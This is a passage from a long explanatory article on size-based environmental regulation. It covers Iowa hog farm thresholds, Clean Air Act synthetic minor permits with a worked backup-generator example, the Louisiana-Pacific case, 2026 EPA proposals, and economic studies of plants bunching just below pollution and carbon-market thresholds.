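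Downstream of the largest hog farms, concentrations of ammonia, a common pollutant from manure, fell by 6 to 8 percentage points (6 to 8 percent in the press release). The drop was greatest in months of heavy rain, when lagoons overflow and manure washes off fields, which suggests that better storage and more careful spreading were responsible. Chen and colleagues found little or no evidence of improvement in phosphorus, which feeds algae, or in dissolved oxygen, which fish need.

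Pollution rose downstream of the mid-sized farms that the new rule exempted, and these farms had also become more common relative to large ones. Taking both changes into account, Chen and colleagues estimate that the rule had little discernible effect on Iowa's water quality overall. In the press release, Chen says the regulation "incentivized many smaller and mid-sized operations to enter the industry" and stay under the threshold.

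Cancelling the rule's entire benefit is a much larger failure than the census figures would suggest. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar farms, all would have exceeded the threshold without the rule, and each would have put 100 units of pollution into a stream. If the rule cuts a regulated farm's pollution by 20 units, full compliance keeps 2,000 units out of the stream. If eight farms stay just under the threshold, the rule keeps out 1,840. An avoidance rate of 8 percent therefore reduces the benefit by about 8 percent, however large the cut per farm. To cancel the other 1,840 units, mid-sized farms would have to add as much pollution as about 18 extra farms.

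Several things could explain the gap. Avoidance in Iowa may have been well above the national average, or may have grown after 2007. Companies may have built four smaller sites instead of one for 10,000 hogs, and an avoidance rate calculated for farms between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs may not fully reflect that. Small farms may also have expanded towards the threshold, each producing more manure than before.

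Many of the new mid-sized farms might have opened even without the rule. If so, their pollution came from the industry's growth, and the rule left Iowa's streams cleaner than they would otherwise have been. The main dispute over the Iowa result is whether the threshold caused the offsetting pollution or only failed to cover it. The national trend gives some support to the view that the threshold was a cause. Hog farms across the country were getting larger, so costs alone would not have favoured rapid growth in mid-sized farms.

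The overall effect was not statistically different from zero, so the rule could still have produced a small gain or a small loss. The estimates also weakened between versions of the study. The working paper, *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (2024), reported a fall in ammonia of 6 to 9 percentage points and a modest improvement in oxygen, which the published article no longer supports. Iowa's result may not carry over to states such as Nebraska, where few farms avoided the threshold.

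Lade told the university that the livestock rules "probably deserve a rethink". The 1,250-head threshold that EPA rejected in 2003 would have covered many of the farms where pollution rose downstream. It would also have been harder to avoid for farms that wanted close to 2,500 hogs, since they would have had to give up half their animals to get under it. But new farms could still have opened with 1,249, and regulators, who had issued permits to fewer than a third of the operations under the old rule, would have had many more to oversee.

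## How a synthetic minor permit works under the Clean Air Act

A factory owner can build a plant large enough to exceed a Clean Air Act threshold and still stay below it by accepting a permit that limits how much the plant can run or pollute. A hog farmer who wants to stay below 2,500 head, by contrast, has to keep fewer hogs. The permitted plant is called a synthetic minor source, meaning that it would be a major source without the permit because it could run at full capacity all year. A plant too small to reach the threshold even without a limit is a natural minor source, which EPA usually calls a true minor.

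Owners often accept emissions limits to keep a plant below the major-source threshold. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) counted 27,498 synthetic minor sources nationwide in 2019, compared with 12,282 major sources. It gives the example of a new plant that could emit 150 tons a year and accepts limits that reduce this to 95.

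### Several thresholds, depending on the programme

The Clean Air Act defines a major source separately for each of its main permit programmes. All figures below refer to a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit in a year given its design and enforceable limits.

| Programme | Potential to emit that makes a plant major |
|---|---|
| Operating permits, for plants already running | 100 tons a year of a pollutant, and less in badly polluted areas |
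| Toxic air pollutants | 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant, or 25 tons of several together |
| New construction where the air meets federal standards | 100 tons a year in 28 listed industries, 250 tons in all others |
| New construction where the air fails a federal standard | Usually 100 tons a year, falling to 50, 25 or 10 tons for smog-forming pollutants in the worst areas |

The 28 industries in the third row include large fossil-fuel boilers, glass fibre plants and charcoal plants. Regulators apply most of these thresholds to one pollutant at a time, so a plant can be major for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and minor for every other pollutant.

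A plant can also be major under one programme and minor under another. A factory outside the 28 industries that could emit 200 tons a year in a clean area needs an operating permit as a major source, but not the stricter review of new construction. It therefore helps to know which threshold a synthetic minor's limit was written to avoid.

### What major status costs

The review of new construction is usually the most expensive part. In areas that meet the federal standards, a major plant must install the best available control technology. *Detail and Delegation*, a 1990 law review article by Oren, describes this as the greatest reduction in emissions achievable after weighing cost, energy use and environmental effects. The required control must be at least as strict as any national standard for that type of plant.

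The owner must also show that the plant will not raise local pollution by more than a fixed amount. At the time Oren wrote, most clean areas could add no more than 20 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre to their annual average. An area that started at 50 could rise only to 70, even though the federal standard was 80.

All this might delay the start of building by two years. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp*, a case about two wood-panel factories, the federal judge Alfred Arraj (1987) noted that an applicant generally had to collect air measurements for a year beforehand, and that EPA could then take up to another year to decide.

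In areas that fail a federal air quality standard, a major plant must meet the lowest emission rate that similar plants achieve and obtain offsetting reductions from other plants.

An operating permit costs less, because it mostly gathers a plant's existing obligations into one document and generally adds no new pollution controls. But owners must report their monitoring results and certify each year whether they complied. EPA has 45 days to review the permit, and the public then has 60 days to petition against it, according to *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn. EPA also recommends full inspections, typically every two years for major sources and every five for synthetic minors at 80 percent or more of the threshold, known as SM-80s. It has no such recommended schedule for smaller synthetic minors.

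Major status also makes later expansion harder. At the time of the wood-panel case, new equipment at a major plant went through full review if it added 100 tons a year of carbon monoxide or 40 tons of volatile organic compounds, the vapours given off by solvents, glues and heated wood. A minor plant can add far more without that review. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, describes an expansion at a minor plant as minor if the expansion alone stays below the major-source threshold.

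A minor plant usually still needs permission to build, but Congress left the details largely to the states. Some states write an individual permit for each plant, while others let owners sign up to a general permit that sets the same conditions for many similar plants. Each state must be able to block construction of even a minor source if it would cause a breach of the air standards.

### Potential to emit

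Federal rules define a plant's potential to emit as "the maximum capacity of a stationary source to emit a pollutant", given its equipment and the way its owner designed it to run. Actual emissions may be lower. The rules treat enforceable limits as part of the design, including pollution control equipment and restrictions on operating hours, fuel or materials.

EPA originally calculated potential emissions as though a plant had no controls. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court told the agency to include the effect of controls already in place. EPA's 1980 rules also counted enforceable limits on how a plant operates, which the court had not required. This change allowed plants to become synthetic minors by running less.

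The calculation has three parts, as set out by two EPA officials, Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*:

potential emissions = emission rate at full capacity × share of capacity used × hours of operation

If a permit doesn't limit a plant's capacity or hours, the regulator calculates its potential emissions as if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours in a year. A cap on hours reduces the operating time used in that calculation, and a cap on fuel, raw materials or output reduces the throughput. A filter or catalyst reduces the emission rate, provided that the permit requires the owner to keep it working.

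### An example with 40 generators

Suppose a site has 40 diesel backup generators of 2.5 megawatts each, with an assumed emission rate of 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Running all 40 at full load for an hour produces 100,000 kilowatt-hours and emits 600 kilograms of nitrogen oxides, or about 0.66 US tons.

| Hours a year at full load | Nitrogen oxides (tons) | Why the figure matters |
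|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | about 5,800 | Running all year, with no limit |
| 500 | about 331 | EPA's default for emergency generators |
| 378 | 250 | Threshold for most new construction in clean areas |
| 151 | 100 | Usual threshold for an operating permit |
| 38 | 25 | Threshold in some badly polluted areas |
| 15 | 10 | Threshold in the worst areas for smog |

The hours are inversely proportional to the emission rate. At 9 grams the site would reach 100 tons after about 101 hours, and at 3 grams after about 302. A catalyst that removed 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides would raise the limit from 151 hours to roughly 1,510. The owner could also accept a cap on fuel. If each engine burned 175 gallons an hour at full load, the site would use about 1.06 million gallons in 151 hours.

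EPA issued separate guidance for emergency generators in September 1995 because few people would expect them to run all year. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page updated on October 1, 2026, still cites that guidance. The guidance treats 500 hours as a reasonable default for a bad year, but lets an owner or regulator use another figure if, for example, the history of local power cuts supports it. At 500 hours, the 40 generators have a potential to emit of 331 tons, above both the 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds. A 300-hour cap would lower that to 198 tons, making the site a synthetic minor source for new construction in a clean area but still a major source for operating permits. To stay below both thresholds, the owner must keep each engine under 151 hours, and would probably accept a lower cap to leave some margin.

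Federal engine standards set their own limits on running hours, which are easy to confuse with a cap in a plant's permit. Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025) explains that certain emergency engines can run without limit in an emergency but only 100 hours a year otherwise. In May 2025 EPA (2025) confirmed that some engines may run up to 50 hours a year to supply power outside emergencies. During hot weather in the spring and summer of 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders, some of which could require data centres to run their backup generators. EPA treats running under those orders as emergency use, so it doesn't count towards the 50 hours.

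These rules determine whether an engine still qualifies as an emergency engine. They do not by themselves loosen a cap that an owner accepted to stay a minor source. Some states count every hour an engine runs. EPA does not limit emergency running, but Virginia allows 500 hours in total for all purposes, according to the state's environmental agency (Virginia DEQ, 2025). A plant with a 151-hour cap could therefore exceed its permit in a long power cut while complying with the federal engine standard.

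The example also shows that a synthetic minor permit may or may not reduce pollution. If the generators run for 20 hours a year, in tests and short power cuts, they emit about 13 tons with or without a 151-hour cap. The cap would matter only in a year when they would otherwise run for longer than that. If the owner had planned to run them for 400 hours a year, they would have emitted about 265 tons, and the cap prevents about 165 of those. EPA's database would list the site as a synthetic minor in either case.

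### The Louisiana-Pacific case

The leading case on which permit limits count in deciding whether a plant is a major source began in 1983, when the Louisiana-Pacific Corporation came to Colorado to make building panels from wood wafers. It built plants at Kremmling and near Olathe. State permits limited each plant to 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, well under the federal threshold of 250 tons for new construction. After the company tested the chimneys' emissions in March 1985, EPA concluded that both plants were major sources and should have gone through federal review.

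Louisiana-Pacific asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the state caps kept both plants below the threshold. Judge Arraj refused in October 1987. The company had started building each plant months before the state issued its permits, and the violation occurs when construction begins. The state had also revoked and changed the permits after EPA's notices. Finally, he held that a blanket cap on emissions does not reduce a plant's potential to emit, even if the federal government can enforce it.

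His third reason has had the most influence on later permits. The federal definition mentions control equipment, hours, and the type and amount of material, which all describe how a plant runs, whereas a cap of 78 tons limits only the resulting emissions. Arraj thought regulators could check a limit on hours or materials against purchasing and production records, company letters and managers' testimony. He wrote that compliance with a blanket cap "would be virtually impossible to verify or enforce".

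EPA also lost part of the case. The Kremmling site had an old waste burner permitted to emit 500 tons of carbon monoxide a year, and EPA first argued that the new plant was an expansion of that major source. The company had stopped using the burner and had dismantled it by the time EPA issued its formal notice. The law let EPA sue only over a violation that continued for 30 days after the notice, so Arraj dismissed that claim.

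The remaining claims went to trial. According to EPA's *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation* (1988), a summary of the March 1988 decision, the court found that the Kremmling plant had violated the rules but that EPA had not proved its case on Olathe. The company had gained no economic benefit from the violation, but the court fined it $65,000 to avoid appearing to approve of wilful disregard for the rules. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day of violation, so the fine was less than the maximum for three days.

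### Why an annual tonnage cap is not enough

Hunt and Seitz turned the ruling into instructions for permit writers. A limit had to be federally enforceable, which usually meant that it came from a state permit programme approved by EPA. It also had to be enforceable in practice, now called "practicably enforceable" in the field.

A cap in tons usually fails the second test because few plants measure their tons. They calculate them from hours, fuel and an emission rate. An inspector who visits the 40 generators with only the words "95 tons a year" in the permit would have to reconstruct that calculation, and could not see from the engines or their records whether the owner was over the limit. Here is how the same limit might look in a form that an inspector could check:

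| | Bare cap | Practicably enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 95 tons of nitrogen oxides | 143 hours for each generator, with an emission rate of at most 6 grams per kilowatt-hour |
| Period | A year | Any 12 months in a row, added up every month |
| Method | None stated | An hour meter on each engine, and a test of the exhaust |
| Record | None stated | A log of hours, open to inspectors |

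Under the guidance, a permit that restricts both the type and the amount of fuel should state them as separate conditions, so that regulators can enforce one if the other proves hard to monitor. If the limit depends on a control device, the permit should include the operating conditions the agency assumed when it estimated how well the device would work. A plant with a limit on hours or output should keep a log.

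Hunt and Seitz also wanted short periods, generally no longer than a month, so that regulators would not have to wait long to establish a violation. They allowed longer limits for plants whose use varies widely and unpredictably, such as emergency boilers, but only as rolling totals. For plants that close for part of the year, they suggested a separate limit for each month. For example, a drier that shut every winter could be limited to zero hours in each month from December to April.

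They ruled out calendar-year limits entirely, because an owner could use two years' allowances back to back. With a cap of 151 hours per calendar year, the owner of the generators could run every engine for 150 hours in December and another 150 in January. The site would emit about 198 tons in two months without breaking the limit in either year. The same cap on a rolling 12-month total would be broken, because the total would reach 300 hours by the end of January.

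The guidance allowed limits on emissions alone in only two cases. Plants whose control equipment is hard to check during an inspection could use short-term emission limits, such as pounds per hour, if they installed instruments that measured their emissions continuously. Some painting and coating operations that use many products in unpredictable amounts could also use emission limits if they recorded what they used and calculated their emissions every day.

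### Sham permits and later changes

A company can accept an enforceable limit without intending to keep it. Hunt and Seitz describe a power company that adds a 12.5-megawatt generating unit and asks for a permit limiting it to 240 hours a year, less than 3 percent of the time. If the company designed the unit to run constantly, it presumably plans to have the limit relaxed after it gets the permit. EPA considers such a permit void from the start, and the company can face penalties for building without a major-source permit.

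Intent is hard to prove, so the guidance lists places to look for it: an application for a major-source permit, applications for funding, forecasts of demand and production, and statements by company representatives. A bank lending money for a power plant, for example, would want to know how many hours the company expected to sell power.

If a plant later becomes major only because the regulator relaxed its limit, federal rules require it to go through the review for new construction as though building had not yet started. The owner of the 40 generators might then have to fit controls to engines already in place in order to run them for 600 hours a year. This possible expense gives owners a reason not to accept a limit they expect to outgrow.

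### Who has to be able to enforce the limit

After the 1989 guidance, industry complained that EPA ignored effective state limits when it calculated a plant's potential to emit if only the state could enforce them. Later the same month, following a settlement with industry groups, EPA issued revised construction rules. According to Oren, they gave far less relief than the agency had originally proposed. Industry challenged the new rules in August 1989 in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*.

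In 1995, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in two cases on whether emissions limits had to be federally enforceable to count. In *National Mining Association v. EPA*, which concerned the toxic pollutant programme, the court held that EPA had not justified ignoring effective state and local limits merely because the federal government could not enforce them, and it sent the matter back to the agency. A few weeks later, in the Chemical Manufacturers case, it struck the federal enforceability requirement from the construction rules.

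EPA responded by also accepting limits that only a state or local agency could enforce, so long as they were "legally and practicably enforceable". Some state codes now use that phrase. Illinois General Assembly's *Potential to Emit* uses the newer wording, but Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Potential to Emit*, from a different part of the state's rules on major sources, counts a limit only if it is federally enforceable. A limit that only the state can enforce could therefore lower a plant's potential to emit under the first definition but not the second.

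After the change, limits still had to be checkable, but it was less certain that anyone other than the state could enforce them. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a federally enforceable limit as one that both EPA and private citizens can enforce. If only the state can enforce a limit, the plant's neighbours depend on the state to act.

EPA does not appear to have revised the definition of potential to emit in 2025 or 2026. Its web page for data centre developers still refers them to the 1989 guidance and two documents from 1995, and lists no change to the definition among its new rules and upcoming actions. In its July 2026 proposal on minor permits, EPA describes synthetic minors as plants that accept "enforceable" limits, without the word "federally".

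### A cheap cut, or a way around stronger controls?

EPA has always regarded this kind of avoidance as legitimate. Its web page describes one of the 1995 documents as a framework that lets plants "legally avoid requirements" of the toxics and operating permit programmes. The argument for it is that the regulator gets a binding promise with little burden on anyone. Without such permits, the owner of generators that emit 13 tons a year would have to go through a review designed for plants that emit hundreds, and officials would spend time on it that they could spend on larger polluters.

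Critics reply that a synthetic minor source can be a very large plant. In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the term "minor source" misleading because many such plants are large industrial sites, including data centres and some power plants, that accepted limits to face less stringent requirements. She argues that they can still have a major effect on people nearby. EPA's auditors similarly say that SM-80 sources may be significant emitters even though they are not major sources.

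Much of this disagreement depends on what a full review would have required. The table compares three possible outcomes for the 40 generators, again with invented figures. It assumes a major-source permit would allow 500 hours.

| Outcome | Emissions in a normal year of 20 hours | Most the permit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic minor, no catalyst, 143 hours | 13 tons | 95 tons |
| Major source, catalyst that removes 90 percent | 1.3 tons | 33 tons |
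| Major source, no catalyst | 13 tons | 331 tons |

If the review would have led to catalysts, most of the possible reduction is lost under the synthetic minor permit, in normal years as well as bad ones. If the review would have approved the same engines without catalysts, the synthetic minor permit is better, because normal emissions are the same but the legal limit is much lower. Either outcome is possible, because regulators weigh cost when they choose the best available technology, and a catalyst on an engine that rarely runs is expensive per ton of pollution removed. Catalysts are easier to justify the more the owner expects to use the engines.

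Annual limits also do not reduce emissions in the worst hour. The 40 generators emit 0.66 tons in any hour when they all run, whether the cap is 143 hours or 500, and federal air quality standards include a one-hour limit on nitrogen dioxide. The owner of a major source has to show that the plant will not breach the standards. For minor sources, the state must have a procedure for checking this, but federal rules give it much more freedom in deciding how. A plant with a synthetic minor permit could therefore meet the annual threshold and still expose people nearby to high levels of nitrogen dioxide during a power cut, unless the state also looked at short periods or restricted how many engines could run at once.

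The argument for synthetic minor permits also assumes that plants keep to their limits. That depends on how well states write and check the permits, and auditors have found problems with both.

### Two proposals in 2026

Here, F from the earlier model is the extra cost of being a major source rather than a minor one. In 2026, EPA proposed two changes that would affect F without altering any threshold.

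The first would make major status less burdensome. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, published in May, would let owners build parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before they receive a major-source permit. Gibson Dunn lists concrete pads, utility infrastructure and some types of buildings as examples. Owners who accept limits mainly to avoid a long wait before starting construction would have less reason to do so.

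The second would make minor status easier to obtain. Since 1973 EPA's rules have required states to give the public 30 days to comment before approving new construction, whether the plant is major or minor. The July proposal would remove that requirement for minor plants and leave the decision to the states.

EPA gives both legal and practical reasons for its proposal. It argues that Congress wrote detailed requirements, including public participation, for major sources and left them out for minor ones. When it consulted state and local agencies in 2022 and 2023, many were surprised that the 30-day requirement applied to every minor project. Some told EPA that they lacked the staff to comply and that they received very few comments when they did invite them on small projects. Other agencies invited comments only on particular kinds of project, such as synthetic minors. This suggests that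 they saw a difference between a large plant with a limit and a small plant without one, whereas the proposal treats both the same.

A coalition of nearly 200 groups asked EPA to withdraw the proposal, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026). EPA told Marketplace that the proposal would not weaken emission standards or force any state to change its programme. A state that wanted to drop public comment would first have to hold a hearing on the change and get EPA's approval. EPA had not finalised the proposal by early October 2026.

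The effect of EPA's proposal on synthetic minors would depend on which programme they had avoided. EPA warns states that if they approve a minor project without public comment, people may be able to challenge that decision later, when the plant applies for an operating permit. A site capped at 198 tons would still face that later review, but a site capped at 95 tons usually would not, because it accepted the cap to avoid needing an operating permit. Some states set such caps through a separate kind of state operating permit, and the proposal would not change the public comment rules for those permits. In other states, the comment period that EPA proposes to make optional may be the neighbours' only chance to ask whether the owner really intends to run the plant so little.

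## Plants just under 100 tons of air pollution and 25,000 tons of carbon

If owners often accept permit limits to escape the major-source rules, the potential to emit in American permits should cluster just below the threshold. Economists have found this clustering, but they have not yet worked out how much pollution the limits prevented. In California's carbon market, the threshold applies to a plant's actual emissions, so an owner cannot get under it by accepting a limit on paper, and the evidence of avoidance there is much weaker.

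### The spike in the permits

Ozaltun and colleagues collected the potential to emit of 46,348 plants in nine states and describe their study as the first to examine that figure plant by plant. They have 426,968 yearly records, about nine per plant, mostly from after 2000. They report that about half come from Illinois, followed by Louisiana and Kentucky, but their state shares add up to 109 percent, so at least one is too high. If the whole error is in Illinois, its share is 40 percent.

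Because the thresholds apply to one pollutant at a time, for each plant the researchers used the pollutant with the highest potential emissions relative to its threshold. That pollutant was volatile organic compounds in 40 percent of the records, and nitrogen oxides and particulate matter (dust and soot) in just under a quarter each. The 100-ton threshold applied to 82 percent of the records and the 25-ton threshold to 15 percent. Another 2 percent had a 10-ton threshold, which applies in the air district around Los Angeles.

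Plants cluster just below the legal threshold, whether it is 100, 25 or 10 tons. Round numbers or a popular boiler size can't easily explain why the cluster moves with the threshold, so this is good evidence that owners respond to the rule.

Plants above the threshold also get more attention from regulators. Ozaltun and colleagues combined inspections, compliance certificates, violations, formal and informal enforcement actions and fines into one index, which is about 0.5 standard deviations higher for major sources. Part of that gap is automatic, because major sources must file a compliance certificate every year. Fines probably contribute little. The chart of formal actions with a penalty runs from −0.005 to 0.015, so if it counts actions per plant per year, the two sides differ by at most two fines a year for every 100 plants.

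### Real cuts or paper limits

Ozaltun and colleagues sum up the spike by writing that "many large firms shrink to avoid regulation". What shrinks, though, is the amount a plant could emit. To see what happened to actual emissions, they compared the permits with state emissions inventories for plants within 20 tons of their threshold on either side. Average actual emissions were between 6 and 16 tons a year, and plants used between 18 and 22 percent of their potential. (The tonnages are low for plants near a 100-ton threshold, probably because the average includes plants near the 25-ton and 10-ton thresholds.)

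At that rate, a plant that could emit 120 tons would emit about 24. Its owner could accept a limit of 96 tons without changing anything, and the plant's emissions could still quadruple before reaching it.

The share of its potential emissions that a plant actually emits can help distinguish real cuts from those made only on paper, because the ways of getting under the threshold affect that share differently. The table shows a hypothetical plant that lowers its potential emissions from 120 tons to 96.

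| What the owner does | Recorded emissions (tons) | Share of potential used | Did pollution fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (potential still 120) | 24 | 20% | No |
| Fits a filter that catches a fifth of the pollution | 19.2 | 20% | Yes |
| Accepts a cap on hours that the plant never reaches | 24 | 25% | No |
| Takes a unit that closed years ago off the permit | 24 | 25% | Not now, though it may have when the unit closed |
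| Uses a lower emission rate in both the permit and the inventory | 19.2 | 20% | No |

The slides include the case of ExxonMobil, which in 2019 amended the permit for a chemical works in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to remove a synthetic rubber plant that it had already shut. Nothing suggests that the company was trying to get under a threshold. But an owner elsewhere who updated an old permit in the same way would appear in the data to have just cut pollution.

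If most of the spike came from caps that plants never reach, plants just below the threshold should use a larger share of their potential than plants further away. The share varies by no more than four percentage points across the range, which seems to favour real cuts, but the test is weak. If half of the plants just below 100 tons had come down from an average of 112 tons only on paper, those plants would use 22.6 percent of their potential instead of 20. The average for all plants just below the threshold would then be 21.3 percent, well within the range of shares that Ozaltun and colleagues found.

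Differences between owners who accept caps and those who don't could hide even that small rise. Owners who run their plants least have the least to lose from a cap, so they are the most likely to accept one. A plant that could emit 120 tons but emits only 18 would use 19 percent of its potential after accepting a 96-ton limit, and would look just like a similar plant that had never needed a limit. The inventories are not a fully independent check, because most plants calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. An owner who uses the same flawed emission rate for the permit and the inventory will get matching but incorrect figures.

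A better test would separate natural minor sources from synthetic ones, but Ozaltun and colleagues class plants only as major or minor. They therefore group a plant too small ever to emit more than 95 tons a year with the site that has 40 backup generators, which could emit 5,800 tons a year and has a permit for 95. If most plants in the spike are natural minors, companies have been building smaller plants, much as hog farmers opened farms below 2,500 head. If most are synthetic minors, the spike shows how popular the permits are but is little evidence about pollution. Ozaltun and colleagues could probably separate the two groups, because EPA's database labels synthetic minors and they already use EPA's enforcement records.

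### What 124 tons means

To estimate what the rules cost, Ozaltun and colleagues built a model of how owners choose a plant's size. Owners differ in productivity, and the more productive ones run larger plants that pollute more. Each owner decides whether to open a plant and how much output to give up to reduce its emissions. A minor source pays a charge on every ton, which represents all the ways regulation makes pollution expensive. A major source pays a higher charge on every ton, plus a fixed amount each year.

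As in the simpler example with invented numbers, some owners then stop at the threshold, and nobody chooses a size slightly above it. In the model, the smallest plant that accepts major status is estimated at 123.6 tons, with a standard error of about 1.6. Some real plants do have permits for 105 or 115 tons, so the model includes a random error, typically about 8 percent of a plant's size.

The 124 tons is what the owner of that plant chooses after taking the higher charge into account. To find what the same owner would have chosen without the major-source rules, one can use two other estimates from the model. The number of plants larger than P tons is proportional to P^γ among minor sources and to T × P^γ among major sources, where γ is −0.517 and T is 0.867. The charge changes the size of plants but not their order from smallest to largest, so the plant has the same number of others above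 it in either case:

preferred size = 123.6 × 0.867^(1/−0.517) ≈ 163 tons

In the model, every owner who would have wanted a potential between 100 and 163 tons stops at 100. Their plants make up about three-quarters of those that would otherwise have had a potential of 100 to 200 tons. For hog farms between one and two times their threshold, the comparable figure was 7.7 percent. The model leaves out inertia, so three-quarters is probably too high. But a higher share than for hog farms makes sense, because a hog farmer has to give up animals, while a plant using a fifth of its potential may give up nothing.

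The model does not allow for an owner who accepts a cap and goes on emitting 24 tons, because it treats potential to emit as a fixed multiple of actual emissions. In the model, a plant that lowers its potential by a fifth also lowers its pollution by a fifth. If many owners accept caps without polluting less, the model overstates the pollution that the threshold prevents. It also overstates the burden of being a major source, because it attributes a large response to owners avoiding a large cost, when lowering potential emissions on paper may have been cheap.

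The site with the generators is also hard to fit into the model, in which no plant comes down to the threshold from a preferred size above 163 tons. A synthetic minor permit can bring a plant down from thousands of tons. The model's random error is also an odd fit for permits. It is as likely to raise a plant's figure as to lower it, so about half of the owners aiming for 100 tons would accidentally become major sources. An owner who signs a permit knows the limit it sets and usually leaves a margin.

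### What is still missing

Ozaltun and colleagues give early estimates of what regulation costs a plant per ton of pollution: $2,961 for particulate matter, $1,822 for volatile organic compounds and $364 for nitrogen oxides. They base these estimates on average employment of 38 people, an average salary of $52,915 and the average emissions of each pollutant, and do not yet use the spike. Multiplying each estimate by the plant's average emissions gives about $23,700 a year for each pollutant, or 1.2 percent of payroll. Particulate matter looks eight times as expensive per ton as nitrogen oxides only because the average plant emits 8 tons of particulates and 65 tons of nitrogen oxides. The summary at the front of the slides gives a different figure for volatile organic compounds, $1,000 a ton, followed by a question mark.

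They plan to use the model to compare the present rule with five alternatives. One treats every plant as a minor source and another treats every plant as major. A third treats them all as minor but keeps total emissions at their current level. For the last two, they will look for the best fixed cost and the best threshold. The Census Bureau must clear the results because they use its confidential factory data. In August 2026 Shapiro's web page still listed the project as work in progress and offered only the slides. Until the comparisons appear, this work can't show whether a threshold of 100 tons is better than one of 50 or 200.

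### Clustering in California's carbon market

California's 25,000-tonne threshold should give firms a strong incentive to stay below it. In the model Oumarou uses, a firm above the threshold pays for every tonne it emits, including the first 25,000. Auction prices for allowances rose from $10 to $22 a tonne over the period studied, so reaching the threshold would cost a plant $250,000 a year at the start and $550,000 by the end, less the value of any free allowances.

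Under the California Code of Regulations' *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements*, as in force in September 2024, a plant at 25,000 tonnes must also hire an outside verifier and keep its meters accurate to within 5 percent. Smaller plants can file a short report without meeting either requirement, but only if they have owed no allowances in any year of the market's current compliance period. A plant that exceeds the threshold for one year can therefore lose the short report for longer than that year. The state amended the reporting rule again, effective September 1, 2026, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026).

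Oumarou's chart for 2013 shows many more firms just below 25,000 tonnes than in 2011, and a sharp drop at the threshold. The results of a formal test for a break, using the method of Cattaneo and colleagues, are less clear. The table gives the test statistic for each year. Absolute values above 1.64 are significant at the 10 percent level, and those above 1.96 at the 5 percent level.

| Year | All firms | Firms present in 2011 |
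|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| 2014 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| 2015 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| 2016 | 1.08 | −0.07 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.89 |
| 2018 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 2019 | −0.70 | 0.87 |
| 2020 | 1.93 | −0.18 |
| 2021 | 2.03 | 2.64 |

For all firms, the test is significant at the 5 percent level in 2017 and 2021, and only at the 10 percent level in 2015 and 2020. It is not significant in 2013, the year shown in the chart. If the nine years were independent, chance alone would produce two or more results at the 5 percent level about 7 percent of the time. But mostly the same plants report every year, so the years are not independent and the true probability is hard to know. The rising price of allowances might explain why the later years look stronger, although 2018 and 2019 do not fit that pattern.

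The direction of the result is also uncertain. McCrary's test gives a negative number when firms crowd below a threshold, and so does the usual version of the test that Oumarou ran. By that convention, the four significant values, all positive, would mean more firms just above 25,000 tonnes, which is the opposite of avoidance. Oumarou may have used the opposite sign but does not state the convention.

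Oumarou concludes that new firms caused the clustering, because it disappears from the 2013 chart when only firms present in 2011 are included. The explanation, as with hog farms, is that adapting an existing plant costs more than designing a new one to stay under the threshold. But in 2021 the strongest result in the table, 2.64, was for firms that had been there since 2011. Either established firms had begun to respond by then, or the pattern is partly noise.

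### A change in who had to report

This data counts a firm as new if it was not reporting before, and California changed its reporting rule at about the time the market began. The California Air Resources Board's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Regulation* (2010) explains that only power plants then had to report emissions between 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes. The board proposed requiring all other plants of that size to report too, so that it could monitor what was happening "below the cap", as its staff wrote in *Revisions to the Regulation for Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010). It adopted the amendments in December 2010.

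That change could produce the pattern in the 2013 chart even if no firm deliberately stayed below the threshold. If 30 plants emitted between 20,000 and 25,000 tonnes every year and eight of them were power plants, the data would include eight under the old rule and 30 under the new one. A researcher comparing the two years would see 22 extra plants just below the threshold. All 22 would look like new entrants to the industry, and leaving them out would make the excess disappear, as it did for Oumarou.

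It could also explain the jump of more than ten percentage points in the share of firms below the threshold. If 30 percent of 600 reporting plants were below it and a net 100 small plants were added, the share would rise to 40 percent. The board expected the number of reporters to grow from about 600 to 750, although some of the new ones were fuel suppliers. The new rule also let power plants below 10,000 tonnes stop reporting, which would have lowered the share, but just under 25,000 tonnes the rule could only add plants.

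Two other results in Oumarou's paper fit this explanation. Firms that joined the data emitted about 43 percent less than established firms in the same industry and city. This shows only that they were smaller, as newly reporting small plants would be, though Oumarou takes it to mean that they were closer to the threshold. Firms that left the data emitted about 87 percent less than comparable firms. Some may have closed, but others may have fallen below the reporting threshold and kept operating, like the Massachusetts plants that stopped filing chemical reports.

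The reporting rule cannot explain a break in 2017 or 2021, because by then plants on both sides of 25,000 tonnes had been reporting for years. And if the old rule had hidden most plants just below the threshold, the test should have shown a break before the market began, with too few firms below. Oumarou writes that the test was not significant in those years but gives no figures, and the test could easily miss a break in a sample of this size.

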